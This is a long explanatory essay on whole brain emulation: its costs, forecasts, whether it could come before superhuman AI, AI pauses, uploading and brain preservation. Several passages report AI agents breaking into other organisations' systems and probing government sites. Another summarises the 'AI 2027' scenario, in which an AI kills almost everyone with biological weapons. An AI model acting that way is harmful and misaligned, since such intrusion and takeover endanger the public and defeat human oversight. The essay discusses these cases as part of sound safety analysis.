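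Having enough computing power doesn't supply the missing data. Schons says a single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple neurons, several times as many as a worm has, but no one has faithfully emulated a worm.

Cheaper chips would reduce the cost of running AI as well as emulations. At prices anywhere near those in the LessWrong memo, the first human emulations would cost far more to run than they could earn doing work that people or AI models can do.

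## Whether the order could be changed on purpose

Some AI safety researchers would like human emulations to arrive before superhuman AI, because an emulated person would start out with human values. AI built from scratch might pursue goals that nobody intended, and its makers might notice too late. The first emulations would cost tens of thousands of dollars an hour, too much to be practical as workers, so the reason to want them early would be safety. People who think emulation is safer could try to make it come first by spending much more on it or by slowing AI development.

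### The safety argument for emulation

Anna Salamon, in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, described an informal poll at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference about advanced AI. The vast majority of workshop participants who answered thought emulation would be a safer route to AGI. Salamon's own first reason was that people already know a lot about human psychology. A project could choose whom to emulate and design institutions for the emulations in advance, which is much harder with an unfamiliar kind of mind.

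In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon also argued that getting to emulation first could give researchers more time to work on AI safety. The United States was about four years ahead of the next country in building a nuclear bomb. If the leader in an AI race had a similar lead and got to emulation first, it could run emulated researchers a thousand times faster than people, turning its four years into 4,000 years of thinking about how to build AI safely.

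This no longer looks realistic for early emulations. The LessWrong memo puts their likely top speed at about five times human speed, so an emulation would experience twenty years in four calendar years. Running a thousand of them would take 20 million AI chips, half the number the memo expects to exist worldwide at the end of 2026.

Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, also concluded that emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, but for nearly the opposite reason. Earlier emulations would run on slower computers, so their effects would be more gradual and people would have time to adjust. A thousandfold speedup would give Salamon's researchers their 4,000 years, but it would also make the change very abrupt. On today's chips the change would be gradual, but the emulations would have little extra time to think.

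Interest in the idea revived as AGI forecasts shortened. In May 2023, about thirty researchers met near Oxford to consider whether they could speed up emulation enough to matter. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) gives three conditions for the strategy to work: AGI must not be extremely close, a concerted effort must be able to speed up emulation significantly, and the effort must not create other serious risks. Many participants already thought AGI might be close. A year later, Foresight Institute brought together 60 experts in Berkeley to discuss emulation and brain implants as ways of making AI safer.

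*First human upload as AI Nanny* explores the more modest possibility that imperfect uploads, working with narrow AI, could police the development of more dangerous systems without being superintelligent themselves.

### Why copied people could be dangerous too

Salamon acknowledged in her talk, with a picture of marching soldiers, that plenty of people with human values have done terrible things. She also said emulation could not be a stable end state, because emulated researchers could design AGI faster than biological ones. The world would still end up with AGI unless someone stopped the research permanently. She thought emulation probably improved the chances of a good outcome, but she was unsure whether anyone could make it come first.

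*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) examined how copying would affect a society of emulations. An employer could save an emulation at its most alert, run a copy for an hour's work, delete that copy and start again from the saved version. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on short tasks. Most people would object to being deleted, but some might accept it if they cared more about a shared cause, or thought that another copy's survival was as good as their own. In a competitive market, groups of copies who accepted deletion, which Shulman called superorganisms, could outbid everyone else for computing power.

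The same technique could keep a workforce loyal. A government could test one emulation exhaustively, fill its army and police with copies, and replace each copy before its opinions had time to change. Shulman noted that it could use them to protect a democratic constitution or to make a dictatorship permanent. A superorganism made of such copies might also be more willing to start a war. Ordinary people would see a nuclear attack as a catastrophe if 90 percent of their own population died as a result, but a superorganism could restore its lost members from saved copies once it had new hardware.

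Shulman also saw benefits. Two countries that distrust each other could send joint teams of emulated inspectors to enforce a treaty, then reset them so they took no secrets home. He thought the best course might be to select and test early emulations carefully enough that they would use such powers well.

His economic scenario depends on emulations being cheap. No government could staff a police force at $40,000 an hour for each officer, so this danger would come later, if at all. The danger also applies to AI, which companies can already copy and reset. Emulations would differ from AI in having human values, and those depend on how accurate the copies are.

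Shulman (2012) wrote in *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?* that it would be reassuring if the first widely used emulations were mentally stable, loyal and humane. The LessWrong memo's author doubts that they would be. Ordinary drugs and small genetic differences can change how people think and feel, so an emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might behave like a drunk or insane person. The author also suspects an AI system could be easier to trust, because its makers can inspect and test it much more thoroughly.

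Testing emulations raises a moral problem that could slow their development. Making thousands of copies of someone, testing changes on them and deleting the failures might harm thousands of conscious beings. Participants at the 2023 workshop discussed failed uploads and the mistreatment of emulations, and Salamon thought moral objections might prevent some of the safety measures she described.

The safety argument is most convincing for an accurate, unmodified copy of a well-chosen person, running near human speed. But such an emulation would have little power to stop a company elsewhere from building superhuman AI. To be useful, emulation would have to arrive well before superhuman AI, or governments would have to restrain AI in the meantime.

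### What a crash programme could shorten

Schons gives a sequence that a crash programme could follow, with each step depending on success in the one before:

| Step | Cost | Date | How far out he could be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly or young fish | About $100 million | 2029–2034 | Not given |
| Mouse | About $1 billion | 2030s | Ten times the cost, ten years later |
| Human | Tens of billions | Late 2040s | Ten times the cost, 20–50 years later |

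His dates already assume that someone provides the money. A programme with this budget would therefore be on schedule, and to finish earlier it would have to spend more or use the money better.

Extra money would help most with work that can be done in parallel. Twice as many microscopes can image a brain in half the time. A well-funded laboratory could record and map dozens of flies or fish rather than one, and compare methods directly instead of relying on expert opinion. Schons proposes a "Brain Fab", a single facility with its own imaging, recording, animal housing and computing. The 2023 workshop likewise concluded that emulation would need a large organisation with a shared goal, which universities are poor at providing.

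Money does much less to speed up steps that have to happen in order. Researchers need results from small brains to know which molecules to label in larger ones, and Schons says they might discover that they need hundreds of labels instead of a few. They could begin imaging a mouse brain before the fly model works, but if they collected the wrong data, they would have to start again with another mouse. An experiment on how a memory changes over a month also takes at least a month, regardless of funding.

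Schons's schedule runs for about 22 years, from 2026 to about 2048. A crash programme would have to go nearly four times as fast to finish by October 2032, Metaculus's median date for the first general AI system. A programme that only halved the time would achieve human emulation in about 2037.

Sandberg's model gives less reason for hope. In each of his scenarios, serious work on scanning starts at some point in the next thirty years, and a crash programme would remove that delay. If the work started at the beginning of 2027 and computing were no obstacle, the median date for having both the scanning and the neuroscience would be about 2051, compared with 2064 in his main results, and the chance of having both by the end of 2032 would be only about 4 percent. The median is this late because of the wide spread for neuroscience. Sandberg's bell curves for scanning and neuroscience are both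 centred on ten years, but their standard deviations are ten and thirty years, and he dropped the minus sign from any negative draw.

Some people at the 2023 workshop were far more optimistic. Robert McIntyre of Nectome discussed uploading a human within five years and said a project could scan a whole human brain in a year for less than $100 million. Schons's estimate for a first human wiring map is about a thousand times higher. McIntyre's five-year timeline ends in 2028, and no one has yet mapped even a mouse's brain. Another group there wanted to model glia and the signals that bypass synapses, and expected a complete model to take 50 years. The two timelines differ largely because people disagree about how much biology matters, and spending more on microscopes would not settle that disagreement.

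A third group proposed a shortcut called Lo-Fi Mouse Uploads, which would cost about $10 million. Like the earlier idea, it would train a neural network on recordings of a mouse's behaviour, but researchers would also scan the mouse's brain afterwards to check whether the network works in the same way. This might produce something mouse-like long before anyone understood a mouse's neurons. For humans, though, it would weaken the reason for wanting emulation first. An Effective Altruism Forum essay, which argues that emulation research does more harm than good, points out that trained parts might perform well without working as a human brain does. The result could resemble a person for thirty seconds and then gradually become something else.

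Large budgets have also failed before. According to Foresight Institute, the billion-dollar European Human Brain Project damaged the whole field's credibility. The 2023 workshop's three winning projects received $6,000 between them. By the LessWrong memo's estimate, one billion dollars would be 10 to 50 times what the world spends on emulation in a year, so a donor could transform the field, but doing so soon enough for emulation to arrive before superhuman AI is much harder.

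Private investors are unlikely to pay for a crash programme. Jacob Cannell, another speaker in 2023, argued that emulation makes economic sense only if it costs no more than AGI. If it costs more, as now seems likely, the money would have to come from governments or from donors who wanted emulation for its own sake.

### How long AI would have to wait

Two AI companies briefly slowed down in 2026 in response to incidents in which their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. OpenAI said it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). Anthropic suspended some higher-risk training for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

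Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for "an extra year or two" in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He wanted outside evaluators inside AI companies, an industry agreement on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he agreed about the pace. Later that month OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models and said it would resume only when confident in its additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (September 2026).

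The US government has not backed a halt. On 29 September, Donald Trump promised never to "stifle" AI. The same day, he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The United States and China have also agreed to hold talks on advanced AI, with the next exchange due by November.

Emulation would need a far longer halt to AI than anyone has proposed. If a halt delays AI by its own length, it must last at least as long as the gap between the date AI would otherwise arrive and the date of emulation for emulation to come first. The table shows this gap for two AI dates: Metaculus's median for general AI, and the Forecasting Research Institute experts' median for AI that beats strong professionals, assuming it arrives before 2100.

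| Emulation forecast | Date | Halt needed if AI is due in October 2032 | Halt needed if AI is due in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schons, optimistic | About 2048 | 15 years | None |
| Sandberg, median if computing allows it | 2064 | 31 years | 14 years |
| Metaculus, median | November 2073 | 41 years | 24 years |
| Neuroscientists, median | 2125 | 92 years | 75 years |

Superhuman AI might arrive some years after general AI, which would shorten the halts in the third column. But computers would probably keep improving during a halt, so AI could catch up quickly once the halt ended. A halt based on a median forecast has only about an even chance of being long enough.

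The halt would have to survive changes of government, and any country or company that broke it could gain an enormous advantage. If it had a 5 percent chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 46 percent chance of lasting 15 years, a 20 percent chance of lasting 31 years and a 12 percent chance of lasting 41 years. Nobody knows the real risk, but even a fairly stable agreement would probably fail before the median dates for emulation.

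A crash programme and a halt to AI research would work better together. If the programme halved Schons's schedule and emulation arrived in 2037, a halt of a little over four years would be enough to put emulation before general AI. That is still more than twice what Amodei asked for, and the scenario assumes both an optimistic forecast and a very successful programme. The emulations would also need time to do something useful before AI research resumed.

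If the world could hold back AI for 15 years, it might not need emulation to make AI safe. Researchers could spend those years working directly on AI safety, using existing AI systems. Supporters of emulation could answer that this work might fail, and that a halt needs a way to end well. That is a reasonable argument for including emulation research in a long halt, but a weaker one for starting a halt so that emulation can come first.

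### Whether paying for emulation would speed up AI

A crash programme could also backfire. Salamon said that emulation mainly needs progress in computing, brain imaging and computational neuroscience, and that this progress would also speed up brain-like AI. The Effective Altruism Forum essay extends this to argue against emulation research in general. Its author says that solving nearly all the problems would be wonderful, but that solving 5 to 95 percent of them would be quite bad, because AI companies could use the partial results. A project is much more likely to end up in that range than to succeed completely.

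The author considers two ways to change the order and rejects both. A project could try to copy the brain without learning how any part of it works, but its researchers would have to build and test models of small parts along the way. Or it could keep its results secret until it succeeded, but it seems implausible that a very large project could reach human emulation without leaks when people change jobs and others can learn a lot just from hearing that something works. Secrecy would also conflict with the advice of Eckersley and Sandberg, who tentatively favoured open research, assuming that people can secure the computers that run emulations.

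The LessWrong memo's author tried to put a number on the harm. The estimate multiplies neuroscience's share of AI progress, taken as 3 percent, by the size of a $100 million investment compared with a year's spending on relevant neuroscience, taken as 7 percent:

0.03 × 0.07 × 365 days ≈ 0.8 days.

The answer ranges from 0.2 to 4 days under more cautious and more generous assumptions. The 3 percent comes partly from a list of 20 major advances in deep learning. The author judged that neuroscience had contributed directly to only two, both from before 1990: the original idea of a neural network and a type of network used for images.

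This is persuasive about a typical $100 million grant, but less so about a project that comes close to success, which is what worries the essay's author. The author agrees that AI has taken little from neuroscience so far, but thinks this is because neuroscience has not got very far. A history of small contributions can't rule out a large one when researchers work out how the cortex learns. The memo does consider a sudden breakthrough, with a 20 percent chance per decade of a discovery that brings AI forward by five years. Neuroscience would then account for 10 percent of AI progress instead of 3, and the harm from spending $100 million would rise to two or three days.

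A crash programme would also be much larger. If the speed-up to AI grew in proportion to spending, $30 billion would bring AI forward by about eight months on the memo's central figures and by more than three years on its highest. The effect would probably be smaller, because most of the money would go on microscopes, storage and computing, from which AI companies would learn very little. Even so, the speed-up could cancel a good part of the delay that Amodei wants.

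The memo's author thinks the same $100 million would bring emulation forward by only about nine days. The calculation assumes that AGI arrives first and then does most of the remaining work, making most earlier research obsolete. If AGI is ten years away, for example, everything the field does before then might save two months, and $100 million would be about 15 percent of the field's spending. Ten times the money would save only about half a month.

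The two estimates suggest that a modest grant would help emulation more than it would help AI, but wouldn't change the order. They don't show what the money would do if AI were decades away or governments had halted it. In either case, researchers would have to do the work themselves, and $100 million could pay for Schons's entire first step. The figures are also rough guesses, and the author calls the framework for the second estimate deliberately very stylised.

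How the money is spent probably matters more than the total. Steven Byrnes, who argues that brain-like AI would come before emulation, supports mapping the brain's wiring, and the essay's author is somewhat sympathetic to this exception. Maps and better microscopes reveal little directly about how the brain learns. But Salamon thought that computational neuroscience, which has to explain what the maps mean, was the most likely bottleneck. Funding it would do more to speed up emulation than funding maps, but it would also bring researchers closer to the learning rules that an AI company could use. According to the essay, a company called Flourish has already raised $500 million, and one of its neuroscientists says it wants to find the brain's "core algorithm".

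## How soon emulation could follow superhuman AI

If superhuman AI arrives first, it might develop emulation much faster than people could. Cold Takes' *Digital People FAQ* argues that advances in AI this century could quickly lead to digital people, meaning conscious people who exist as software and are easy to copy. The most optimistic detailed estimate of the delay is about six months, but forecasters have given only a 1 percent chance to uploading within five years of AGI.

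### Uploading in AI 2027

*AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others, is a detailed story about how superhuman AI might arrive. Uploading comes up briefly in both of its endings.

In the first, an AI company races ahead, and by mid-2028 its AI far surpasses human geniuses in every field. Two years later, the AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons, and robots scan the victims' brains "for future study or revival". By 2035 the scans are stored in a memory bank. Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors remark in a footnote that this arguably means only a few people died.

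Nobody runs an emulation in this ending, which doesn't explain how the robots scan so many brains. At the LessWrong memo's most optimistic speed, scanning 8 billion people would take about 128 trillion microscope-years. So the AI would need a far better method than any now known, or its scans would have to be much too coarse for emulation.

In the second ending, the company slows down to build a safer AI and still reaches superintelligence in April 2028. A note to the section on 2029 lists decisions that society must make, including whether people may upload their brains and copy themselves without limit. This suggests that in the scenario, uploading is possible, or close enough to need rules, within a few years of superintelligence, although the story doesn't show anyone doing it.

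In *AI 2027*, physical work still takes time even with superintelligent managers. In early 2028 the AI designs robots at superhuman speed, but companies still have to buy equipment and convert car factories. The conversion goes about five times as fast as it did in the Second World War. If emulation research sped up by the same factor, Schons's 22-year schedule would still take more than four years.

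### Amodei's compressed century

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei gives uploaded minds as an example of the "sci-fi" tone that leads people to take AI forecasts less seriously. His concern about the tone is separate from whether such technologies are possible or likely.

In passages quoted by Lockwood in *From Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei predicts that AI will compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years. He is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in the same period, but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in a single year.

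This forecast covers biology and medicine and gives no date for uploading. If work on emulation sped up tenfold, Schons's 22 years would shrink to a little over two, and his slowest schedule, which is 50 years longer, to about seven. The neuroscientists' median of 2125 would move up to about ten years from now. Schons already allows for some help from AI, so dividing his figures by ten probably understates the delay.

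### The fastest route in detail

The most detailed estimate, from the LessWrong memo, is that if AGI arrived tomorrow, a human emulation would take about six months at the very optimistic end and could easily take more than a year. The six-month figure assumes superintelligent AI, about $10 billion spent on equipment, and success at every step on the first try. The main steps have to happen in order, because a mouse test would show little without knowledge of some of the rules by which neurons change, and scanning a human before the mouse test worked would be reckless.

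| Step | What AI could make nearly free | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Find the rules by which neurons change | Choosing experiments, designing simulations | Growing neurons, waiting for them to change |
| Test the method on a mouse | Tracing neurons, proofreading, fitting the model | Chemistry, imaging, checking behaviour over long periods |
| Scan a human brain | Tracing neurons, proofreading | Chemistry, imaging, building thousands of microscopes |

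According to the memo, finding the rules is the critical uncertainty. Researchers already have good equations for what a neuron does over milliseconds. They know much less about how it changes over hours and days, which can depend on gene activity and newly made proteins. To find out, they could grow neurons of a known type in a dish, stimulate them, wait, and then preserve them and measure their molecules. Each measurement would cost $30 to $100, but the neurons need one to three months to mature, and each can be measured at only one moment because preserving it kills it.

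With 60 microscopes and five automated systems for growing cells, a laboratory could make a million measurements in about a year for $100 million. That might be enough if each type of neuron follows its own simple rules. If the rules depend heavily on context, researchers might need 100 million measurements, which would cost $5 billion to $10 billion and could use up the whole budget.

Simulating the molecules avoids the wait. But one recent simulation took about ten days on one node of a supercomputer to cover ten seconds of a single chemical process in one dendritic spine, the tiny bump on a dendrite where a synapse forms. Plasticity takes minutes to hours and involves many more processes. The memo puts the cost of one useful simulation at $20,000 to $2 million. A simulation tracks every molecule from start to finish, so researchers might need only a tenth or a hundredth as many simulations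 as experiments on real neurons. Even so, getting the same information from simulations would probably cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as getting it from real neurons.

AI could reduce that cost by inventing better algorithms. The six-month estimate depends on this because it assumes that simulations mostly work. The memo treats the time neurons take to mature as a fixed limit, but a superintelligent AI might find a way to shorten it too.

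For the mouse test, the memo describes two months as optimistic for one round of preparing a brain, scanning it, building the emulation and correcting the method. Imaging need not be the slowest step, since 80 microscopes running at the memo's fastest speed could image a mouse brain in a month. A cautious team might also test the method on monkeys before risking a human brain.

Scanning a human brain would require dividing it into about 1.2 million blocks of a cubic millimetre each. Processing each block would take four or five days, mostly waiting for gels to set and antibodies to soak in, with about 1.5 to 2.5 hours of hands-on work. Scanning the whole brain in a year would take 1,000 to 2,000 full-time workers, or robots doing the same work, and 16,000 research microscopes. Manufacturers now make only a few hundred of these microscopes a year.

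The six-month estimate leaves at most a few months for the scan. A three-month scan would need 64,000 microscopes, with parts costing $3 billion to $6 billion, which fits the budget. But at the slower speed that Collins and colleagues report for these microscopes, the same scan would need about 260,000 of them, with parts costing $13 billion to $26 billion. A one-year scan at that speed would fit the budget, at $3 billion to $7 billion. So the memo's estimate of more than a year is much more plausible than six months.

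Uploading a second person might take less time than uploading the first. The memo predicts that the rules for how neurons change are probably broadly similar from person to person, with most individual differences in the wiring. If so, researchers would have to do most of the work on the rules only once. They could also reuse the microscopes.

### Why it could take much longer

Schons's doubts about how far AI can speed up a long chain of physical steps apply here too. If 5 percent of his 22-year schedule were work that AI couldn't speed up, that work alone would take 13 months. Besides the chemistry and the hands-on skill, he mentions the cost of specialised equipment and the ethics of working with human brain tissue.

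Failures would add to the delay. Suppose there are 24 steps, each with a 95 percent chance of working the first time. The chance that all of them work the first time is

0.95^24 ≈ 0.29,

or 29 percent. These numbers are only an illustration, and the larval zebrafish project, with its hundreds of attempts, was evidently less reliable.

An AI with enough robots could try many versions of a step at once, so it might not need hundreds of attempts in a row. But it could not learn from a mouse emulation until one was finished. Schons was asking how AI might affect his own schedule, and he did not estimate how long emulation would take after superhuman AI.

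Forecasters on Metaculus have been even more sceptical that uploading would follow quickly. In November 2025, 76 of them gave a 1 percent chance on the question *Five years after AGI, will human mind uploading have happened?* (will_aldred, 2024). The forecast depends heavily on what counts as AGI and as uploading, so it is weaker evidence than it looks. Under a weak definition of AGI, superhuman AI might arrive several years after AGI, leaving little of the five years for emulation.

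On a related question, Metaculus forecasters gave a 65 percent chance that radical life extension would be widely available five years after AGI, so low expectations of AI in medicine don't seem to explain the uploading forecast. Different people may have answered the two questions, but the gap suggests forecasters see uploading as a much harder problem, or as something fewer people would pursue.

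### What the disagreement depends on

Much of the disagreement is about how capable the AI would be. The memo counts from AGI but assumes a superintelligent AI that can design experiments and simulations far better than people can. An AI that merely matched good scientists would help, but it might still need years to work out how neurons change. *AI 2027* has only months between AI that can do most research and AI far beyond any human, so the distinction hardly matters in that scenario. If the gap lasted a decade, emulation could arrive more than ten years after AGI and still follow superhuman AI quickly.

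The number of whole-brain trials matters just as much. Suppose an AI spends six months finding the rules, goes through six two-month rounds with mice, and then scans a human brain in a year. That takes two and a half years, even if the microscopes are ready in time. A failed human scan would add another year. Thirty rounds with mice instead of six would take five years on their own.

Checking the result could also be slow, because an emulation might behave normally for an hour but become confused or depressed after several months. At five times human speed, the likely maximum on today's chips, observing a year of its experience would take about ten weeks. If its personality drifted, the team might have to correct the rules and restart the test.

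Two or three years seems a more reasonable estimate than six months if the AI is far more capable than human scientists and someone is determined to build an emulation. Ten years would not be surprising if whole-brain trials kept revealing biology that the emulation lacked.

Someone would also have to want an emulation enough to pay for it. Ten billion dollars is less than 2 percent of what Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend on capital projects in 2026, so a rich company or government could afford the development. But AI would be the better and cheaper worker, so according to the memo, the reason for building emulations would have to be something that specifically requires a human, such as preserving a particular person. Governments might also forbid emulation, especially if the first attempts required killing volunteers.

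Metaculus has another question on how many digital people there will be five years after AGI, if there are any. The median answer from 35 forecasters was 375,000. If each were an emulation running on 20,000 H100s, together they would need 7.5 billion chips, 75 times the memo's forecast for the end of 2027. The forecasters must expect far more chips, emulations that need much less compute, or digital people of some other kind.

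### What to look for before then

Automated proofreading will probably give the first evidence, but it won't settle much by itself, because both Schons and the memo's author expect software to take over nearly all of this work. If PATHFINDER and its successors still left many mistakes in swollen tissue, or in samples much larger than a cubic millimetre, even the memo's longer estimate would look optimistic.

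A more informative test will come once proofreading is cheap. If mapping a larger piece of mouse brain then takes months instead of years, the physical steps must be easier to speed up than Schons thinks. If software finishes its part in days but the project still takes years because gels tear or stains spread unevenly, he is probably right.

Laboratories where AI plans the experiments and robots carry them out could test his point about hands-on skill. A good test would be for such a laboratory to record and map the brain of a fish from a species it had never worked with. Success within about ten attempts, without technicians who had spent years learning the method, would be strong evidence for a short delay. Success at routine chemistry would be much weaker evidence, because its methods are already reliable.

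An AI might also predict how synapses will change over several days, before anyone has measured those changes. If its predictions proved accurate for many types of neuron, the memo's hardest step would look much easier, and researchers might be able to skip some of the slow work of growing cells. But if every new type of neuron needed its own long series of experiments, even a superintelligent AI could spend years working out the rules for how synapses change before it was ready to emulate a mouse.

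## What the order means for uploading as a path to human continuity

If emulation arrives years after superhuman AI, the delay will matter most to people who argue that humans can upload themselves and become machines rather than be replaced by them.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the classic version in *Mind Children* (1988). He expected robots with human intelligence to be common within fifty years. Like grown children, they would go their own way while their human parents "silently fade away". He proposed uploading as a way for people alive today to share in the robots' future. In his story, a robot surgeon scans a thin layer of a conscious patient's brain and writes a program that behaves the same way. The patient can switch between the tissue and the program to compare them. Once the patient is satisfied, the surgeon removes that layer and starts on the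 next.

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, expresses the hope in the subtitle of his latest book, *The Singularity Is Nearer: When We Merge with AI* (2024). He expects AI to reach human level by 2029 and microscopic devices to link people's brains to computers in the 2030s. In the early 2040s, he expects these devices to be able to copy a living person's memories and personality.

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson treats ems as humanity's descendants, whose lives may seem as strange to us as ours would to our ancestors. But he expects most ems to be copies of fewer than a thousand unusually productive people. Everyone else would have to live on investments.

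Only Hanson's version of uploading needs emulation to come before AI. In Moravec's scenario, the surgeon is a very capable robot, and Kurzweil expects human-level AI more than a decade before anyone can copy a mind, so AI arriving first wouldn't refute either of them. But both assumed that people would still be able to join the machines after the machines had surpassed them.

### Uploads in a world that already has superhuman AI

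Uploading could not let humans keep up with AI during the transition. Even if emulation followed superhuman AI by only two or three years, AI could already be running laboratories, companies and perhaps armies. The first uploads would have ordinary human abilities and run at perhaps five times human speed.

Engineers might improve the uploads later, but they could improve AI too, and probably more easily. An upload changed enough to keep up might also retain little of the original person. Kurzweil proposes connecting living brains to computers in the meantime. Schons says that implanted electrodes usually record up to about 1,000 of the brain's 86 billion neurons at a time, so such a merger in the 2030s would require extraordinary progress. None of this matters much to people who only want to go on living, since they don't need to be as clever as an AI.

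If superhuman AI came first, people who hoped to upload would depend on that AI being under control or well disposed towards them, and on whoever directed it. In the first ending of *AI 2027*, the AI stores scans of the people it has killed, and no one ever runs them. Even in a much better future, a few executives or officials might decide who could upload.

Supporters can reply that everyone will depend on AI in this way, since a hostile AI would be just as dangerous to people with bodies, and a friendly one would probably help anyone who wanted to upload. This is largely right, but an upload would be more exposed because whoever owned its computer could pause, copy, edit or delete it, perhaps without anyone else noticing. In the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, where six MIT researchers discuss the idea, Catherine Liang warns of problems with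 consent, ownership and the legal rights of digital minds. Uploads would need those rights from the start, and by then humans might no longer decide whether to grant them.

Uploads would also struggle to earn a living, because AI would do most work more cheaply. Running an upload for a year would cost about $350 million on today's chips. Computing would have to become 10,000 times cheaper to reduce this to $35,000, which would take about 27 years if the cost halved every two years.

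But in such an economy, people with bodies couldn't live on wages either. Both groups would need investments, public support or a share of what AI produced. Superhuman AI might also make computing cheap much sooner. Unlike a person with a body, an upload could be stored at very little cost until someone could afford to run it. The five-compartment model of a human brain takes up about 2.7 petabytes, which would fit on roughly $30,000 worth of hard disks.

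Uploading someone after superhuman AI arrives would still continue their life, if uploading can do that at all. Healthy people could wait for it, provided the transition to AI went well, and medicine might help them live long enough. Metaculus forecasters thought radical life extension was far more likely than uploading to arrive within five years of AGI. If they are right, waiting will become easier and uploading less urgent.

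### Why the first emulation would probably be nobody in particular

The first human emulation might not help anyone who wants to survive as an upload. Schons expects it to be generic, because researchers will almost certainly have to combine data from many brains to get enough. They might take the wiring from one brain, neuron recordings from others, and molecular measurements from still others. He considers the flawless transfer of a whole identity even more speculative than a generic emulation.

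Pooled data could be enough for a generic emulation because it only has to behave like some normal human. If a tenth of its synapses had typical strengths instead of accurate ones, it might still talk and reason well. An upload with the same errors could lose memories or become a noticeably different person. To upload someone, researchers would need

- a nearly complete and accurate map of that person's brain, from tissue they can scan only once;
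- the strengths of that person's own synapses;
- any differences in genes or proteins that affect how the person's neurons respond and learn;
- some way to tell whether they had got the right person.

Checking that an upload preserves a particular person would be difficult. Researchers can compare a generic emulation with the normal range of human behaviour, but they couldn't compare an upload with its original, who would be dead. Friends might mistake an inaccurate upload for the person, just as they might be fooled by a language model trained on the person's diary. One possible test is for the person to memorise a random password before dying and leave a sealed copy that the team can't see. An upload that recalled the password would have kept at least one memory, although it might still have the wrong character.

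Generic emulations might satisfy people who mainly want the future to contain human-like minds, but they would not satisfy someone who hoped to live to see that future.

### Whether a copy is the same person

Even an upload with every memory intact might be a different person, although Moravec argued otherwise. He held that a person is a pattern and a process, and that the person survives if the process continues. He called the rest "mere jelly". On this view, moving to a computer is no more a death than the gradual replacement of the body's atoms.

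Opponents imagine a scan that leaves the original unharmed. The upload would remember sitting down in the scanner, but the original would still be sitting there and would not feel he had gone anywhere. If he isn't the upload while he is alive, it is hard to see how killing him would make him the upload. Liang thinks the risk would be catastrophic if uploading merely copied someone's consciousness while the original died. Caitlin Lienkaemper, another of the MIT researchers, told the McGovern Institute that she doubts she would really be living if she existed only as software, because her body is as much a part of her as her mind.

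Whether an upload is the original person or only a copy doesn't depend on when it is made. Superhuman AI might explain how brains produce consciousness, and it might find a way to replace a living brain piece by piece, as in Moravec's story, which some people would accept more readily than a scan of a dead brain. But two people could agree on every fact about the procedure and still disagree about whether the patient had survived it.

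### How to preserve a brain

People who expect to die before uploading works could have their brains preserved in the hope of being uploaded later. Ordinary cryonics uses chemicals called cryoprotectants to stop ice from forming as the body cools. These chemicals shrink the brain by drawing water out of its cells, which can make it impossible to see which neurons connect. *Honey, I shrunk the brain* reviews a recent attempt to reverse such damage and notes that the data for one important claim are still unpublished. The human data came from one man whose brain had been short of oxygen for two days before he died.

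Aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation avoids most of the shrinkage by fixing the tissue first:

1. Technicians connect pumps to the blood vessels and wash out the blood.
2. They pump in glutaraldehyde, a toxic chemical that links the brain's proteins together and stops its metabolism almost instantly.
3. Over several hours, they slowly add cryoprotectants. The fixed cells now hold their shape, so they don't collapse.
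4. They cool the brain for storage.

Fight Aging!'s *Large Mammal Brain Preservation Prize Won Using a Method of Vitrifixation* acknowledges that vitrifixation kills the brain by present standards. No one knows how to restart the cells afterward, which is why people often associate the method with scanning and uploading.

Cold helps preserve molecules as well as structure. Fixed brains can keep their shape for decades in a jar, according to *Cryopreservation of aldehyde-fixed whole brains* (Garrood, Keberle and colleagues, 2026), but some of their molecules gradually stop binding to the antibodies that researchers use to label them. Expansion microscopy relies on these antibodies to show which proteins are at a synapse, so a scan of a brain kept warm for too long might miss information that an emulation needs.

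### What has worked in animals and people

In 2018 the method won a prize for preserving a pig's brain. A team had to preserve the wiring of a large mammal's whole brain to win, according to the Brain Preservation Foundation's *Aldehyde Stabilized Cryopreserved Pig Brain Evaluation Images*. Aurelia Song, who developed the method and founded the preservation company Nectome, describes the judging in *Independent verification by the Brain Preservation Foundation* (2026). Ken Hayworth, the neuroscientist who started the foundation, spent three days watching her preserve a rabbit and a pig. He put tamper-proof stickers on the samples and later imaged them himself. He and another neuroscientist, Sebastian Seung, then traced neurons through samples from randomly chosen parts of the brain. This is good evidence that the wiring survived, although they could not check the whole brain.

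Pumps took over from the pig's heart while it was under anaesthetic. The law doesn't allow this with people, so a team has to wait until the patient is legally dead. Song concluded from experiments on rats that the procedure must then begin within twelve minutes. Nectome has since preserved another pig after death, with surgery that took four and a half minutes, and the images appear good enough to trace neurons. Future Timeline's *Brain cryopreservation takes a notable step forward* (2026) pointed out that the study was a preprint, not yet peer-reviewed, and that claims about revival remained highly speculative.

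A possible funder, Andrew Critch of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, also watched Nectome preserve a rat. Song waited five minutes after its heart stopped before she began. She then stored half of the brain at −32°C and the other half in an oven at 60°C. Twelve hours later, Critch chose slices from each half at random and sent them to a laboratory at Berkeley. He and the neuroscientists he consulted found both halves traceable and almost equally well preserved. The test was well designed, but it involved only one rat.

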